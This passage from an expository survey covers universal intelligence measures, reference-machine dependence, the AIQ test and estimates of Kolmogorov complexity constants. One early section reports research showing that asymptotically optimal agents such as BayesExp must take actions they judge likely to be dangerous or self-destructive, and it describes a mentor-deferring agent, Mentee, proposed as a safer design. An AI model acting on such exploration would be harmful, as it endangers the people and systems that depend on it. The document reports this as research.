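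BayesExp is weakly optimal in every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter stress that this holds whichever machine is used. They listed strong optimality as impossible, citing a theorem from 2011. Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that achieves strong optimality under geometric discounting, in which each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Inq decides at random when to explore, whereas Leike and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, which probably explains the difference. Simpler kinds of random exploration are not enough, since an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t can miss a feature of the environment that appears ever more rarely.

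So for some agents, the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. This does little for a ranking by Υ, because the score counts rewards from the first round. If each reward counts half as much as the previous one, two copies of BayesExp on different machines have collected nearly all of their score by round 20, long before their averages need to agree. Leike and Hutter see this as the underlying problem for AIXI too, because an agent that discounts the future has to exploit what it knows early, when it knows little and depends on its prior.

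Asymptotic optimality is also a poor substitute for a score. It compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap with no reward counts as optimal from then on, while a cautious agent that earns 0.8 per round forever, when 0.9 is possible, does not. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

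Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this worry. They assume that the true environment never lets the agent approach the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying every sequence of actions. At any time, some computable environment fits all the agent has seen so far and will give maximum reward forever after a neglected sequence, and the agent must do well in that environment too.

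It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction. If the opportunity keeps returning and each attempt carries a risk of at least 1%, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is below 0.005%. Otherwise, the agent eventually loses every real chance of destroying itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. For example, an autopilot that could no longer crash the plane would have little control over it.

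They propose a safer agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor, so someone has to choose a competent one before the agent starts to learn.

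## How large the constant is and how test rankings behave

The invariance theorem can guarantee a ranking only when the translation constant c is at most a few bits. The claim that the choice of machine hardly matters in practice therefore needs evidence from actual machines. This evidence includes estimates of c and results from tests that rank agents or strings on a particular machine.

### Estimates in bits

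Bauwens and colleagues estimate c from the size of real interpreters. They recall that on 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so they suggest a constant of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, far more than the hundreds of bits Kolmogorov expected. They call this a rough analogy. Much shorter interpreters may exist, because the programmers also cared about speed and convenience.

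Leonid Levin tried to reduce the constant by constructing specific optimal machines. He did not calculate how much their complexities would differ from those on other natural machines, but he thought the difference would probably be a few hundred bits at most, and several tens of bits at most for one version. Ideally he wanted a difference of only a few bits, but he conceded that this would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means.

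Gregory Chaitin built a universal machine from a version of the programming language LISP and used it to write equations that describe one particular Ω. John Tromp used combinatory logic instead, in which programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. His *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) presents very compact interpreters for such languages. Bauwens and colleagues report that his universal combinator, which can run any program in the language, takes only 425 bits.

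With the machine fixed, Tromp could replace "up to a constant" with numbers. On his machine, the prefix complexity of a pair of strings x and y is at most 1,876 bits more than the complexity of x plus the complexity of y given the shortest program for x. In notes revised in January 2024, Tromp also shows that a string's prefix complexity is at most 338 bits more than the length of a standard self-delimiting code for it. That code takes about 20 bits for a ten-bit string, so the constant makes up nearly all of the bound.

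The 425 bits are the length of an interpreter written in the language it interprets, and the other two constants come from inequalities about a single machine, so none of these numbers is the distance between two machines. To find the distance from Tromp's machine to another, somebody would have to write an interpreter in each direction, and even that would give only an upper limit on c. The numbers do show that constants of hundreds of bits are normal even on a machine designed to keep programs short.

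### Why hundreds of bits are too many

Levin pointed out that complexity often appears as an exponent, and that in such cases only tens of bits are acceptable.

Bauwens and colleagues give an example from statistics. Suppose someone claims to have produced 1,000 bits by tossing a fair coin. Every sequence of that length has a probability of 2^-1000, so a low probability alone can't count against the claim. They therefore multiply the probability by 2^C(x), where C(x) is the complexity of the sequence. If C(x) is 970, the result is 2^-30, or about one in a billion, which is strong evidence against a fair coin. On another machine the same sequence might have a complexity of 1,000 bits, which would make the result 1 and provide no evidence. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a legal standard of proof on such numbers. They wonder whether the probabilities of a large language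 model could replace 2^-C(x), but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem, because its weights are 2^-K. The table shows how much a score can change under the theorem for constants of different sizes.

| Constant c | Basis | Limit on the factor, 2^c |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | Levin's best case | about 10^9 |
| 300 bits | Kolmogorov's expectation | about 2 × 10^90 |
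| 10,000 bits | Low end of the estimate by Bauwens and colleagues | about 2 × 10^3010 |

Sequence prediction can tolerate a constant of 300 bits, but for Υ the constant becomes a factor of 2^300. A bound that loose does not constrain how agents rank, because any two agents' scores on an ordinary machine differ by a much smaller factor.

The real differences between ordinary machines could still be small. The theorem gives only the worst case, and these estimates don't show that it occurs for agents anyone wants to compare, so that has to be tested by experiment.

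### A test on one small language

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a practical version of the score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was BF, a language with eight symbols. These move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read input, write output, and mark the start and end of a loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

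The test draws an environment by picking symbols at random until it reaches the one that ends a program. Long programs come up less often than short ones, so the sampling supplies the simplicity weights, and the agent's score is its average reward over all the programs drawn. The test therefore doesn't need to calculate any complexities, whereas finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-Test meant running more than two trillion programs. Sampling counts every program for an environment instead of only the shortest, which by the coding theorem changes the complexities by at most a constant.

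In each round, the program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions, then writes a reward, between −100 and 100, and an observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also removes pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus, and rejects programs that lack a read instruction or a write instruction.

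The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all of an environment's rewards. Every environment therefore has an equally likely twin with the opposite rewards. An agent that ignores its rewards acts the same way in both, so its rewards cancel out and it scores zero on average. The random agent and the agent that does nothing therefore tie on any machine with this feature, which rules out one of the most embarrassing possibilities that Leike and Hutter raised.

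One can still rig the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards. Suppose one environment pays 1 in the first round, then pays 1 for switching to another action and −1 for repeating the old one. A second environment pays −1 in the first round, then pays 1 for repeating and −1 for switching. An agent that repeats an action after a good reward and switches after a bad one gets −1 in the second round of both. A perverse agent that does the opposite gets 1 in that round of both, so a machine that gives this pair most of the weight would rank the perverse agent higher.

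Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random picks every action by chance.
- Freq records the average reward for each action, ignores its observations and usually takes the best action.
- Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) is a more general form that also passes each reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
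- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

They tuned the agents' settings on the test and used 10,000 samples for each agent except MC-AIXI, which took too much computing time. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the scores rose in the order of the list, as they expected. With fewer rounds, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its place at the top, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly because its model is more complex, and attempts to adapt it to shorter runs failed. The ranking thus depended on test length even though the language stayed the same.

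In a further experiment, letting the MC-AIXI agent simulate more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it learn larger models seemed to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness then modified the language. They changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, used more cells for observations, swapped the order of rewards and observations, and raised the limit on computing time. The results stayed qualitatively the same, although larger sets of actions and observations slowed all the learners. This somewhat supports Legg and Hutter's earlier remark that natural changes of machine don't alter the order of simple agents. But all these variants are versions of BF, so the translation constants between them are probably small. The agents can also be roughly ordered from weak to strong, and the ranking of such agents is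 the least likely to change.

Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point, but are encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. They expect a language like Lisp to favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog to favour environments with logical rules. They think very powerful agents would score well on any machine, provided the agents can practise on sample environments before the test, but that the choice of machine is important for more limited agents.

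*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reports an attempt to replicate the results in one experiment with the default settings and two that varied the possible actions and observations. The results for Freq and the three Q-learners matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged AIQ the most suitable practical candidate, despite several known limitations.

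Replicating the test shows that its scores are reproducible, but comparing them with scores from an unrelated machine would better show the effect of the constant. Legg and Veness suggested the C-Test's machine, which has three registers instead of a tape and would become interactive if instructions to read and write were added.

Legg and Veness also discuss a 2011 experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which the choice of environments may have had a large effect. The environments had 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and people did no better than a simple Q-learner. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

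### A test that adapts to the agent

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that an examiner can stop at any time, with a more reliable score the longer it runs. For each program that produces an environment, they add the program's length to the logarithm of its longest response time in the first n rounds. The environment's complexity is the lowest of these totals. For example, a 50-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a total of 60. Unlike K, this measure is computable, and it gives little weight to environments that keep the agent waiting for hours.

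The test starts with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for each. After each environment, it increases the time by half, so the limit passes one second after 35 environments. It also multiplies the complexity level by 1 + r/2, where r is the agent's average reward, between −1 and 1. An agent that earns 0.8 at level 10 moves up to level 14. If it then earns −0.4, it drops to level 11.2. The final score is the average reward across all the environments used.

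In one simple set of environments, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid that also contains two objects, Good and Evil, which each repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The reward is 1/(g + 1) − 1/(e + 1), where g and e are the agent's distances from Good and Evil. An agent that shares a cell with Good while Evil is five cells away gets about 0.83. By symmetry, a random agent averages zero, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require of every environment in the test.

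They leave the reference machine as an explicit parameter of the general test and argue that its influence shrinks as the test uses more environments and spends longer on each. They do not prove this, but two features of the design make the score harder to rig.

The test never uses an environment twice and counts each one equally. A machine like Hibbard's, which gives half the weight to a single environment, therefore has little effect on the score through that weighting, because one environment out of a hundred determines only 1% of the score. But the machine still determines which environments appear at each level. If every program that starts with a 1 produced some variation on chess, a large part of the test could consist of these variations.

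The other bans environments in which the agent's actions eventually stop mattering. After any sequence of actions, there must be two continuations of at most n actions that lead to different total rewards. This excludes heaven and hell, on which Leike and Hutter's proofs rely, but it allows environments that closely resemble them. Suppose that after starting with "up" the agent gets 1 or 0.98 in each round, depending on its action, and after starting with "down" it gets −0.98 or −1. A random agent averages zero, and later actions always make a difference, but the first action almost entirely determines the total reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a stricter version in which the difference must be at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which here is 2. This environment satisfies even that version if n is 100, because 100 differences of 0.02 add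 up to 2.

Hibbard's minimum program length would also stop the simplest environments from dominating. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it isn't clear what the minimum should be, and that a test without simple environments can't measure weak agents. Their adaptive test avoids both problems, but their paper contains no trials with actual agents, so it gives no evidence that rankings stay the same when the machine changes.

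### Complexities from small machines

Other researchers have tried to estimate the complexity of short strings, for which ordinary file compressors don't give reasonable results. They use the coding theorem, by which a string's prefix complexity is close to −log2 of the probability that a random program prints it. Their Coding Theorem Method runs all the small machines of some type and counts how often each string comes out. If 1 in 1,024 of the machines that stop print 0101, the estimate for 0101 is 10 bits. The roughly 26.6 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 12 bits.

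Hector Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye, who pioneered the method, compared results from Turing machines with those from two other simple models of computation, cellular automata and Post tag systems. The rankings agreed to some extent. This led to the conjecture that natural models of computation all produce similar frequencies, and that simpler models do so sooner. If that were true, "natural" would have a testable meaning, which the search for a privileged machine lacked.

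Even perfect agreement between two rankings would not limit c, though, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the strings. The machine that needs every bit of its program written twice ranks all strings exactly as the original machine does, yet the difference between their complexities has no upper limit. The constant also has to hold for all strings, while these experiments cover only very short ones. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) concede in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* that the constant can be arbitrarily large, that its size is generally unknown and that it can greatly affect short strings.

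Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues use the theory in *SuperARC* to test frontier AI models on abstraction and prediction. They call their metric "human-agnostic" because it does not rely on questions centred on people, but it still depends on a reference machine.

Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, tested the conjecture about natural models with a language called IMP2. It has assignments, loops and conditions like an ordinary programming language, and was not designed to agree or disagree with Turing machines. Earlier studies had only conjectured that their machines were optimal, so Leyva-Acosta and colleagues proved that their own machine was.

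A program for IMP2 consists of a number, which selects a piece of code from a list of all possible code, followed by the input for that code. If the number has b bits, writing it in a form that marks where it ends takes 2b + 1 bits. IMP2 can simulate any other prefix-free machine when given the number of a piece of code that does so, so each complexity rises by at most 2b + 1 bits. This proves that IMP2 is optimal, but the constant may be large. The paper's sample code for calculating 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 has a number with 90 decimal digits, which takes nearly 600 bits to write this way. Code that simulates a whole machine would presumably take far more.

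The experiment covered all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits and took about 52 hours on a desktop computer. It produced 145 strings, including every string of up to six bits. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues compared the estimates with those from four-state and five-state Turing machines. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Strings compared | IMP2 and Turing machines | Frequency and shortest program, both on IMP2 |
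|---|---|---|
| All up to 6 bits | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 3 bits only | 0.0 | 0.93 |
| 4 bits only | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| 5 bits only | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| 6 bits only | 0.0 | 0.92 |

The overall figure of 0.85 is high because all the machines print most longer strings less often than shorter ones. Among strings of the same length, the machines' rankings are unrelated. The last column compares two ways of estimating a string's complexity on IMP2: its frequency and the length of the shortest program found for it. These agree well at every length, so the method gives consistent results on one machine but not across machines.

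Leyva-Acosta and colleagues caution that IMP2 may need a much larger set of programs before its frequencies settle, and that some choice in its design may have made it less natural than it seems. The way it converts numbers into strings probably explains why the correlations are exactly zero. IMP2 calculates with numbers and converts each one into the string at that position in a list, so that 7 becomes 000 and 14 becomes 111. Small numbers are easier to produce, so within each length the ranking closely follows dictionary order. A machine that treats 0s and 1s alike prints 000 as often as 111, and 001 as often as 110. A ranking with that symmetry always has a correlation of zero with dictionary order. If this is the reason, a minor convention for writing numbers as strings removed all agreement between two reasonable machines on strings of the same length.
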